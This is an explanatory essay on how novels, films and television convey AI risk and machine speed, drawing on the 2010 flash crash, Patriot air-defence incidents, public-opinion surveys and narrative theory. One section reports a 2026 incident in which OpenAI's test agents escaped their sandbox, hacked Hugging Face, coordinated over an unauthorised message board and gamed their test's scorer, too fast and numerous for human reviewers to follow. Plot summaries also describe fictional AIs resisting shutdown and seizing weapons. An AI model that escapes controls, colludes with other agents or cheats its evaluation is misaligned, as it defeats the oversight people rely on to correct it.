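# How fiction and narrative convey AI risk and the speed of machine decisions to the public

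## What is machine speed, and why is it hard to picture?

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Novelists and film-makers were telling stories about it long before any government had a policy on it, and many of those stories are about war. One part of the subject is machine speed, which means that machines can sense, decide and act too fast for a person to follow or to intervene at each step. This is hard to convey in a book or a film because people take those in at their own pace.

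Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, so many AI risks, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, are not existential. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Using one does not necessarily involve loss of control, because the weapon may be doing what its owners want. A flash war is a hypothetical armed conflict that automated systems start or escalate by reacting to each other before people can step in. The name echoes the "flash crash", a stock-market collapse in May 2010.

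### Quick decisions, many copies, rapid progress

People who call AI fast may mean that one system decides in less time than a person would need, that a great many copies work at once, each at an unremarkable pace, or that AI itself is improving quickly from year to year. Stories often combine all three in a single machine that thinks in an instant, is everywhere at once and gets smarter by the hour, but in real cases one can occur without the others.

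Two measures are useful for understanding fast decisions. The speed-up factor is how many times faster a machine thinks or acts than a person doing the same thing, and claims run as high as 10 million. The decision window is the time a person has between learning of an event and the last moment when a decision can still make a difference. The decision window usually matters more to the person at the controls.

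The flash crash took place on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* (2010). At 2:32, New York time, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract on the future level of the S&P 500 share index, and it trades only electronically. The group used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program's flaw was that heavier trading made it sell faster, whatever the reason for the trading, and it kept selling as the market fell. The E-Mini lost 5.1% in the 13 minutes to 2:45:28, then gained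 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

Near the bottom of the flash crash, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were mostly trading the same contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At roughly $50,000 a contract, they traded well over a billion dollars' worth in 14 seconds for a net purchase of about $10 million.

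By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen to less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Five seconds barely gives a person time to read a screen, but it was a real interruption for the trading programs, which could place and cancel orders but could not complete any trade. Individual shares fared worse, with more than 20,000 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 going through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

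*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official who had worked on the inquiry, explains why thirteen minutes was too little time for people to think during the crash. Traders told the investigators that they could not tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data was wrong. Many cut back or stopped trading, which left even fewer buyers. Berman's colleagues then needed three months to assemble the share-trading data. They settled for a minute-by-minute picture after people who knew the systems warned them that nobody could reconstruct the afternoon to the millisecond.

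Programs don't have to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not caused it. *The Flash Crash*, the later journal version of the study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that these traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. Their programs behaved much as they had on the previous three days, but one very large order had put the market under strain.

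In missile defence, the time available for a decision depends on the incoming missile, whereas in a market it shrinks because other traders are quick. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of 3–4 minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and 6–7 minutes for its Al Hussein. The US Army defends against such missiles with Patriot, a radar-guided interceptor system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, considers the engagement of a ballistic missile too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. The operator must instead watch for hours and then catch an error almost at once, a problem an Army general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours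 and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

The general had a reason to ask. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's record against missiles a substantial success. It also noted that the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. Crews had trained to trust the software, and the largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack that never came. Speed was only part of the problem, as the board also blamed equipment that failed to identify friendly aircraft and poor communication between air-defence systems.

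The loss of the F-18 is the more instructive of the two because commanders had already tried to give people more time to decide. After the Tornado was lost, they had units keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer meant only for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired once a launcher was ready.

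Patriot also shows that quick decisions depend little on recent progress in AI. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the early 1970s. Those decades-old rules were enough to outpace a crew. Conversely, AI may improve a great deal from one year to the next and still take hours to do its work.

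### Twelve hundred agents and one reader

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, unfolded over hours and days in July 2026. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was running internal cybersecurity tests on several of its models when they got round the controls that should have kept them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. The models were working as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

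METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, jointly investigated the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish repost of METR's summary, that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. Of these agents, 700 went on to take part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

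One person reading all 70,000 items on that board, at 30 seconds each, would have needed about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour working days. The period under investigation, 7 to 13 July, lasted 168 hours. New items arrived every 8.6 seconds on average, so keeping up would have taken four people reading without sleeping.

But the same traffic comes to about 58 items per agent over the week, or about eight a day. Many office workers send more, and anyone could have read one agent's whole output in half an hour. The traffic came too fast to read because there were so many agents, and that would have been true even if each had written no faster than a person.

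These are crude averages. The items probably came in bursts, and a file can take far longer than 30 seconds to read. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at those seven days, so the count leaves out whatever happened before and after. Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. At 30 seconds per item, if all three had read for eight hours on each of those days, they would have got through about a quarter of the material. They could use software to review the rest, but they would then be relying on a machine's account of what the agents had done.

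### Story time and telling time

Narrative theory distinguishes story time, which is how long the events last, from telling time, which is how long it takes to read or watch the account of them. Critics drew this distinction decades before the French theorist Gérard Genette gave it its most widely used form in a 1972 study of Proust. The handbook entry *Time* lists his four relations between the two: scene, summary, ellipsis and pause. Seymour Chatman, an American critic who applied the scheme to film, added a fifth, the stretch, in *Story and Discourse* (1978). A storyteller could use any of the five to narrate the flash crash.

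| Movement | How the two times compare | The flash crash told this way |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | About equal | A trader stares at a screen for 14 seconds, and the audience watches for 14 seconds |
| Summary | Telling is shorter than the event | One sentence covers the 13 minutes of falling prices |
| Ellipsis | Story time passes and the telling skips it | The film cuts from lunch to the evening news |
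| Pause | The telling goes on while story time stands still | The narrator stops to explain what an E-Mini is |
| Stretch | Telling is longer than the event | Slow motion, with the trades of those 14 seconds shown one after another |

For a printed story the comparison is loose, since people read at different speeds. Genette himself called the duration of a text a "pseudo-time" borrowed from the act of reading. The comparison is exact for a film because its running time is fixed.

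Audiences can only follow events at human pace, however fast the events happen. *Narrative Time*, a guide to these categories, gives live sports reporting as an example of narration that keeps up with the action from start to finish. No commentator could do this for high-frequency trading. At one contract a second, calling the 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds would take seven and a half hours, about 1,900 times as long as the trading itself.

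Slowing events down more moderately makes them watchable, but it also makes something very quick look leisurely and gives viewers a grasp of each step that no trader had on the day. A real-time scene keeps the timing accurate but has almost nothing to show except a puzzled face. Summary and ellipsis preserve the shock of finding the money gone, but they leave out the mechanism, which is what a public trying to understand AI risk would most need to see. There may be no way to avoid these trade-offs. Even the regulators, with subpoena power and months to work, described the share market in one-minute steps.

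The 1,200 agents are hard to portray because they worked at the same time. Slow motion doesn't help, since none of them was too quick to follow. *Time* summarises a difference that the critic Tzvetan Todorov pointed out in 1966: several events can happen at once in story time, but telling is more or less linear and has to take them in turn. Progress from year to year is easier to narrate, since "three years later" is a very old device. With a crowd working in parallel, the teller has to cut between many agents or choose one. One agent's share of the July traffic takes about half an hour to read, and nearly everything that mattered that week happened among the other 1,199.

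## Which stories about AI and war does the public know?

Most stories about AI and war show one machine, or a handful of machines with faces, which avoids the problem of portraying a crowd. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, gives a practical reason. Film and television need bodies, and giving a machine human form is the simplest way to put it into a human drama. The habit is far older than cinema. In Greek legend, Talos, a bronze giant whom the Royal Society calls "the first killer robot", patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at invaders.

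Talos was on his owners' side. Modern writers have more often told uprising stories, in which AI escapes human control and turns on humanity.

### From *R.U.R.* to the Entity

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes artificial workers, governments arm them as soldiers, and the robots rebel and kill everyone but one man. The robots have a grievance, and Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* draws on the play to ask whether intelligent machines might be as justified in revolting as human slaves were. Later, Cold War writers focused more on weapons than on justice for machines.

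In Philip K. Dick's short story "Second Variety" (1953), a nuclear war has ruined both sides, and the Western side fights on with small robots called claws. Underground factories design and build new models without supervision. The latest models pass for people, such as a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear, so soldiers let them into their bunkers. Dick added the idea of a weapon that keeps improving after its makers stop paying attention. By the end, the robots have begun making weapons to use against each other.

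*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones that became a film in 1970, moved the danger from the battlefield to the command post. The United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer that nobody can switch off. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, and the two join forces and use the missiles to blackmail both governments. Colossus's makers can't get in to stop it because they sealed it off to keep saboteurs out.

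HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), became the model for many later fictional machines, though the film has no war in it. HAL reads the lips of two astronauts who are discussing whether to disconnect it, then kills all but one of the crew, staying polite throughout. An Associated Press list of AI films, which the Washington news station WTOP carried in 2026, notes that HAL's exterior hides much of what it is doing.

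*WarGames* (1983) has no villain. A teenager looking for computer games breaks into a machine at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The machine can't tell the game from a real war and prepares to launch missiles. It stops after simulating every possible war and finding that nobody wins. President Ronald Reagan saw the film the week it came out and questioned his military leaders about it.

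James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) combined the rebellious machine with the nuclear arsenal. Skynet, a military computer system, starts a nuclear war against humanity and then sends robots to hunt the survivors. One of them, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, travels back in time to kill the mother of the future resistance leader. This robot gave an abstract danger a human face and let Cameron tell the story as a chase.

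The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), portrays armed machines more favourably than people tend to remember. Its hero is a captured and reprogrammed Terminator. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that this machine protects its human companions, obeys their orders and uses force with superhuman precision.

In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already won a war against humanity. They keep people in pods as a source of power and feed them a simulation of ordinary life, so most people don't know the war happened. A rebel leader says nobody remembers which side started it. The King's Necktie's *Computer Says No or Why I Am Fine with the Robot Uprising* (2019), a post on a personal blog, calls this one of the most chilling versions of the theme and suggests that people with smartphones have gone further by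 welcoming their captors.

The most recent large-scale example is the Entity, the bodiless AI that is the enemy in the *Mission: Impossible* films *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025). It sinks a Russian submarine by showing the crew a target that isn't there, fakes voices and images, and in the later film takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another. The new elements are that the AI makes it hard for people to know what to believe, and that most governments would rather own it than destroy it.

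Indian and Japanese audiences have their own examples, and respondents to a survey by Bode and colleagues named several. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), which Hindi-speaking audiences know as *Robot*, a scientist builds a humanoid for the Indian army. It learns to feel and falls in love with his fiancée. A rival then fits it with a chip that makes it destructive, and it builds an army of copies of itself. The robot returns as a hero in the sequel, *2.0* (2018). Respondents also named *Ra.One* (2011), in which a video game villain escapes into the real world.

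One Japanese respondent mentioned "AI Collapse", probably the 2020 thriller whose English title is *AI Amok*. In it, a medical AI that the whole country depends on starts sorting people by whether they deserve to live. The film shows a kind of uprising, but not a war. Friendlier machines are also common in Japanese fiction. The Royal Society's announcement of its review, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the Terminator, as typical of Western fiction, with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat, as typical of Japanese fiction.

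Most of these plots are about loss of control. *WarGames* is the clearest case of an accident. In *Enthiran*, a human villain tampers with the machine, though by the end the robot is giving the orders. Hardly any are about a government that keeps full control of its AI and uses it to do something terrible.

### How many people have seen these films?

In February 2016, a telephone poll asked 1,021 American adults to pick the best film about AI from a list. According to CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), *I, Robot* came first with 27%, followed by *The Terminator* with 18% and Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* with 9%. *Robocop*, *Blade Runner*, *Ex Machina* and *Metropolis* together received 19%. One person in five had seen none of them. The published results don't mention *The Matrix*, *2001* or *WarGames*, so that fifth presumably includes people who had seen only those films, and the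 share of Americans who had never seen any film about AI was probably smaller.

People who have seen one AI film may not know many others. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304029* (2023) asked 2,201 American adults in April 2023 whether they viewed each of 25 AI films favourably or unfavourably. Sixty per cent had no opinion of *M3GAN*, a horror film about a robot doll that had opened three months before, and 53% had none of *A.I.*, which was more than twenty years old. These figures are only rough measures of familiarity and don't show how many people saw each film, because some people with no opinion may have seen the film and forgotten it, while others may have formed a view from the trailer.

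Familiarity with these films varied by age. Only 38% of people aged 18 to 34 had no opinion of *M3GAN*, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. *A.I.* was best known among people aged 35 to 44, who were about 13 to 22 when it came out. Two films are limited evidence, but the results suggest that people of different ages picture different machines when they hear "artificial intelligence". A 70-year-old may think of HAL, for example, which a 20-year-old may never have encountered.

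It is harder to say how much people rely on films for information. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a survey by Blumberg in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from movies, television and social media. That figure doesn't separate fiction from news broadcasts or friends' posts, so fiction's role could be large or small.

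### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, most of them Western and in English. They sorted the stories these works tell about intelligent machines into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

Each hope leads to the next. People want to stay alive and healthy (immortality), to escape drudgery (ease), to spend the time they gain on whatever pleases them (gratification) and to have enough power to protect that life (dominance). Each hope can also go wrong. Someone who keeps extending their life with technology may become more machine than human (inhumanity), and someone who no longer has to work may no longer be needed (obsolescence). Perfect artificial company may make human company less appealing (alienation). Weapons clever enough to protect their owners may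 turn on them (uprising).

Cave and Dihal argue that control determines whether each hope for AI turns into its corresponding fear. An AI weapon reassures its owners as long as it obeys them. In *Colossus*, the United States builds the machine for dominance, but the machine rises up. An analysis of subtitles from a collection of over 100,000, presented at one of the workshops behind the Royal Society report, also identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme of films about AI.

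The scheme is less useful for war than for work or friendship. It classifies smarter weapons as a hope, which may be true for the country that has them but is hardly true for the people they are aimed at. It also has no separate category for the fear that people in full control of such weapons will use them badly, which is common in people's own answers to survey questions.

### What the British made of the eight stories

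Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, put all eight stories to the British public. They surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel that the market research firm GfK ran for the BBC, and weighted the answers to match the UK population. People who had never heard of AI, or weren't sure, answered no further questions about it. The other 85% saw a one-sentence version of each story, in random order and without a label marking it as a hope or a fear. For each one, they said whether they had come across it in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

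Respondents rated their feelings on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement, and split the likelihood scale the same way.

| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
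| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Only two of the eight stories, ease and immortality, caused more excitement than concern. The other six caused more concern, including dominance and gratification, which the researchers had classed as hopes. For dominance, twice as many people were concerned as excited, although the sentence they read was about strengthening "our military power" with smarter weapons. Cave and colleagues suggest that new weapons worry people no matter who owns them, and that some respondents may not have thought of the armed forces as theirs.

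More respondents had heard of the uprising than of dominance (44% to 30%), but more thought dominance likely (42% to 30%). The British public seems to have known the more dramatic war story better and believed it less. The gap might have been wider if the survey had described the uprising more dramatically. Respondents read only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which involves no violence and arguably describes what computers can already do in chess.

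Men were more likely than women to have heard the dominance story (37% against 23%) and the uprising story (48% against 39%). The researchers suggest this may be because both themes are common in science fiction, which publishers and studios long aimed at teenage boys. To the researchers' surprise, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to know the uprising story (47% against 39%), even though tabloids often put pictures of the Terminator next to harmless news about AI.

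The survey also gives some indication of how readily people think of films unprompted. Before seeing any of the stories, 622 respondents described AI as they would to a friend. A quarter mentioned robots and about 8% expressed anxiety; one wrote, "Computers doing things instead of people. I hate it." But only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named *A.I.*, perhaps because of its title, and two named *The Terminator*. Films could still have influenced respondents' answers, since people can absorb the idea of a killer robot and forget where they got it.

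The survey also predates ChatGPT by more than three years, so its percentages can't be taken as a description of British opinion in 2026. The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the wording that makes two of the percentages harder to interpret. The sentence for obsolescence mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with the one for alienation.

### France, India, Japan and the United States

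Cave and Dihal had built their list mainly from works in English, and Bode and colleagues wanted to know whether people elsewhere knew the same stories about war. YouGov surveyed 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The researchers had planned to compare China, Japan, Russia and the United States, but YouGov couldn't get legal approval in China or Russia, so they chose France and India instead.

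The survey had ten questions, half of them open-ended, and took three or four minutes. It covered the four stories that the researchers thought most relevant to "weaponised AI", which they use interchangeably with "autonomous weapon systems". They also rewrote the descriptions of the stories, which makes comparisons with the British figures risky. Dominance now meant smarter weapons that could both attack and protect their makers, and the uprising involved a malevolent superintelligence that overthrows its creators. Gratification covered companionship, including guardianship. Alienation changed the most. It had been about people preferring the company of machines, but it now concerned what it means to be human and whether a machine can learn it.

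Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries. Alienation and the uprising came next, and gratification last. Bode and colleagues report that most respondents knew all four stories, but in Japan 48% were unsure about gratification, so at most 52% there could have known it. Indians and Americans were the most familiar with the stories overall.

The researchers also asked which story had most influenced people's thinking. The dominance story again came first in every country, and the uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little impact. In Japan, 34% of respondents said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may matter less than people generally assume.

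They may be right, but this survey is weak evidence for it. "Smarter and more capable weapon systems" describes the news as well as fiction, and by that winter reports of drones in Ukraine had been appearing for most of a year, so someone who had never seen a film about AI could have chosen dominance. A fan of *Terminator 2* could also have chosen it, because the film shows smart weapons that attack and protect their makers. Respondents had to pick one story, but the *Terminator* franchise, the most famous in the field, contains at least two of them.

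People's written answers are more revealing. When Bode and colleagues asked whether the four stories had missed anything, few respondents said they hoped AI would help their country dominate others. Many, especially in the United States, worried instead about bad people getting hold of the technology or about weapons malfunctioning. A French respondent thought malicious use was possible or even certain, given "the few unconscious power-hungry people". The researchers treat malice as a separate story and suggest adding it to the list. In this report's terms it is misuse, the kind of AI risk that famous films mostly leave out, so respondents seem to have formed this worry largely without the influence of films.

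More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*. The plots of these films resemble those of the English-language ones, so local films do not necessarily tell a different story. One Indian respondent rejected the premise, writing that Indian audiences prefer "human power stories" to films about AI. Indian respondents were also the most positive about military AI, and several wrote that it would help their army protect people.

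The researchers had expected Japanese respondents to mention more local stories, given Japan's long tradition of robot fiction. The respondents made a few references to anime, and many of their answers were pacifist, such as "There should be no war". The appeal of friendly household robots evidently does not extend to military ones. No French respondent named a French story about military AI, although some quoted the saying, attributed to the Renaissance writer François Rabelais, that science without conscience ruins the soul.

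Bode and colleagues then asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons in real life. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States. In Japan 51% were unsure. In France 39% said yes and no answer had a majority, although the paper's conclusion lists France among the countries where most people reported an influence. The American majority is also uncertain, because even a purely random sample of about 510 people has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

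When the next question asked how popular culture had influenced them, 42% of American, 50% of Indian, 58% of French and 76% of Japanese respondents answered "I don't know". A further 15% of the Indian answers were unusable, some because respondents had pasted text from the internet or, apparently, from an AI model. Some respondents directly connected popular culture to their views. An Indian respondent wrote of popular culture, "It has shown the negative side, so it makes me think". A French respondent said the Swedish television series *Real Humans* had made the need for laws clear. Far more people said that AI needed rules, without mentioning a film or a book.

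The researchers acknowledge that their questions demanded a great deal of introspection, and people are unreliable judges of what has shaped their opinions. They did no statistical analysis, make no claim about cause and effect, and do not generalise from their samples to whole populations. They also mention research suggesting that East Asian respondents tend to avoid extreme answers, so some of the Japanese uncertainty could reflect how people answer surveys rather than what they think about AI. The 57% and 51% are best read as the shares of respondents who believe that films or other fiction influenced them. It would take an experiment to find out whether the fiction actually did.

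### Old films and new AI in 2026

Journalists were still using these stories to explain AI in 2026. The Associated Press list on WTOP opens by saying that AI is taking over the world metaphorically, "for now, at least", and recommends ten films. It links many of them to present-day concerns. It pairs *Simone*, about a computer-generated film star, with actors' fears of losing the rights to their own image, and *Her* with virtual girlfriends. The entry on a more recent comedy, in which a phone assistant leads a robot revolt, includes a joke about technology monopolies and stolen data. Only the entries on *The Terminator* and *WarGames* are about nuclear war.

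This guide to AI films may be older than its 2026 copyright date, since it describes as recent a remark that Cameron made in the summer of 2023: "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." If so, it apparently wasn't updated for 2026. It leaves out the Entity, the AI in two *Mission: Impossible* films, although the first of them also opened that summer.

Daily Friend's *Sci fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026), a May column on a South African opinion site, notes that the fear of machines that run amok, take people's jobs or kill everyone is not new. Its main example is Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), in which a computer called Mike becomes conscious, befriends the technician who repairs it, and helps the Moon's colonists win a war of independence against Earth by hurling rocks at it. Jones published *Colossus* in the same year. The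 computers in both novels can bombard the Earth, but Heinlein's sides with the rebels, and readers mourn it when it falls silent at the end.

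## How do stories show events too fast for a person to see?

Most of the machines in these stories supposedly think far faster than people, but audiences see very little of that speed. HAL talks in a slow, even voice, and the Terminator often walks after people who are running. Actors have to play these scenes and viewers have to follow them, so the machines slow to human pace whenever a person is present. Storytellers who want to show the speed have to present events on the machine's timescale. They may name a time, stretch out a moment, fill the screen with more than viewers can take in, reveal how many conversations a machine is holding at once, or make humans the fast ones.

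### Naming a time

The simplest method is a line of dialogue. In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, tells Sarah Connor, the woman he has come to protect, how the war began. He says the military's new computers "got smart" and "decided our fate in a microsecond". In September 2026, almost 42 years after the film came out, NPR's *Cineplexity* opened a radio discussion of films about killer AI with that clip.

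Reese takes about two seconds to say the line, some two million times as long as the decision took. The audience learns that nobody could have stepped in. But a microsecond means little to most people, and "millisecond", which is a thousand times longer, would have had the same effect. The line also leaves out the much longer period when people were connecting these computers to the missiles and still had a choice.

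Real AI hardware couldn't match Reese's figure of a microsecond. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post about AI chips, Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, needs at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices. This is the basic operation of a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. A typical model does about 200 of these multiplications in a row for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If Skynet were a language model on such a chip, it couldn't finish even the first multiplication in a microsecond.

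In *Terminator 2*, Cameron replaced the duration with a timetable. The reprogrammed Terminator tells Sarah that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns at "a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. The operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet launches missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back at the United States.

The timetable in Terminator 2 is more informative than the microsecond in which Skynet decides humanity's fate in the first film. People have 25 days to notice how quickly Skynet is learning, and they try to stop it. The Terminator gives the exact minute when Skynet becomes self-aware, which makes the story sound like an accident report. But he never mentions how long the panic lasted, which an engineer designing an off switch would want to know. The exact minute also implies that an AI becomes dangerous at one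 particular moment, and that someone could find out when.

### Stretching the moment

Slow motion, which Chatman called stretch, works in print as well as on film. A 2,000-word chapter takes 480 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so if it describes a single second, the writer has stretched that second 480 times. That is a lot for a novel, but some claims about AI involve much larger factors. An AI that thought 10 million times faster than a person would fit about 116 days of thought into one second. A book that took 116 days to read without stopping would run to nearly 42 million words, roughly 70 times the length of *War and Peace*, so a writer telling the story from the machine's point of view has to leave out almost everything.

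"If-Then-Else", an episode of the American series *Person of Interest* (CBS, January 2015), shows only three small parts of an event too fast for a person to see. The Machine, an AI that watches people through security cameras, advises a human team through the earpiece of one member, Root. A rival AI, Samaritan, has crashed the stock market. The team goes to the servers beneath the New York Stock Exchange to stop the crash, finds that Samaritan's gunmen have set a trap, and takes cover. Root asks the Machine for help.

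The scene then seems to carry on. The team splits up, the gunmen close in, and Finch, who built the Machine, is suddenly dead. Then the picture jumps back to the room where Root asked her question. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* review explains that these events were a simulation, one of several plans the Machine tests before it replies. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2015) praises the writers for not revealing this the first time. Viewers are surprised because they assumed that story time was passing, and they learn that a whole gunfight fitted into the pause before an answer.

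In *Person of Interest*, people inside the Machine's simulations move and talk at normal speed, while the real room outside is almost still. The crew shot the extreme slow-motion scenes with a special camera, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else*. Finch dies when the Machine simulates option 336,742, and Root and another teammate die in option 506,738. The Machine settles on option 833,333, which has a 2.07% chance of saving everyone.

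In the third simulation the Machine needs to save time, so the actors describe their lines instead of delivering them. "Coolly delivered sadistic warning," says one. "Self-deprecating inquiry into the time necessary to infiltrate system," says another. It's a good joke that also illustrates how real simulations run faster when they leave out details that don't affect the result.

It is unclear how long all this takes. io9's *Holy Shit, Person of Interest. That Episode Was My Everything* mentions both "valuable seconds" and "millions of nanoseconds", but five million nanoseconds, for example, is five thousandths of a second. If the Machine tried all 833,333 options in ten seconds, each took 12 millionths of a second. If it tried them all in five thousandths of a second, each took 6 billionths of a second. Viewers can't use the clock on the security footage to check, because it is about ten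 minutes off at the crucial moment. Person of Interest Wiki lists this as a continuity error.

The episode shows why speed is useful better than Reese's line does. In the time a person in that room might have had one idea, the Machine can reject hundreds of thousands of bad ones. The A.V. Club contrasts this with the humans, who have to fall back on instinct when time runs out. But viewers see only three of the options, and these look just like reality, so it is easy to forget that each is a guess about what a dozen people will do. The episode includes some signs that they are guesses. The Machine correctly predicts one of the detective Fusco's lines every time, but in the simulations he calls Root "Nutter Butter" and "Nutella", and in reality he calls her "Banana Nut Crunch". The chosen plan also goes wrong at the lift, and a team member who arrives late has to face the gunmen alone so that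 the others can escape.

Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) depicts a machine that keeps getting faster, whereas *The Terminator* gives its machine one fixed, enormous speed. In the novel's prologue, researchers exploring an ancient archive wake a malevolent intelligence. They begin to suspect what they have done and spend days preparing to flee. Meanwhile, Vinge writes, each hour was longer for the intelligence than all the time before. Taken literally, the total time it has experienced at least doubles every hour, and would grow more than 16 million times over in a single day.

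Vinge can do this in a sentence because a novelist, unlike a filmmaker, can simply state that an hour is long. The drawback is that readers learn very little about what fills the hour, though they do learn that speed doesn't guarantee a good decision. As two ships leave, the intelligence finds a data storage device listed in the cargo of one and destroys that ship. The other ship escapes, carrying the researchers' children and the real danger to the intelligence.

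In Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010), Lededje Y'breq is a passenger on an intelligent warship that fights a space battle too quickly for her to follow. The ship's avatar, the humanlike body through which it talks to her, then replays the battle for her in slow motion. This is an honest way to handle the difference in speed, since it shows both the fight and the fact that she had no part in it. But the replay also makes the battle seem like something a person could have watched. Her only account of it comes from the ship, which won the battle and enjoyed it, and she has no way to check whether the ship left anything out.

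### Flooding the screen

Near the end of *WarGames*, the computer at NORAD is working out the codes it needs to launch real missiles. David, the teenager who started the trouble, gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself, and it plays faster and faster, with every game ending in a draw. It then does the same with nuclear war. The command centre's screens show the name of a scenario, missile tracks crossing a world map, and then the result, which is that nobody has won. More scenarios follow, until the screens are flashing too quickly to read and their light flickers over the officers' faces. Then the screens go dark, and the computer concludes that the only winning move is not to play.

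Viewers can read the first few wars on the screens, but eventually they can't keep up. This makes them feel their own limit in a way that a line of dialogue about microseconds couldn't. The characters in the room can't keep up either, because they are watching the same screens.

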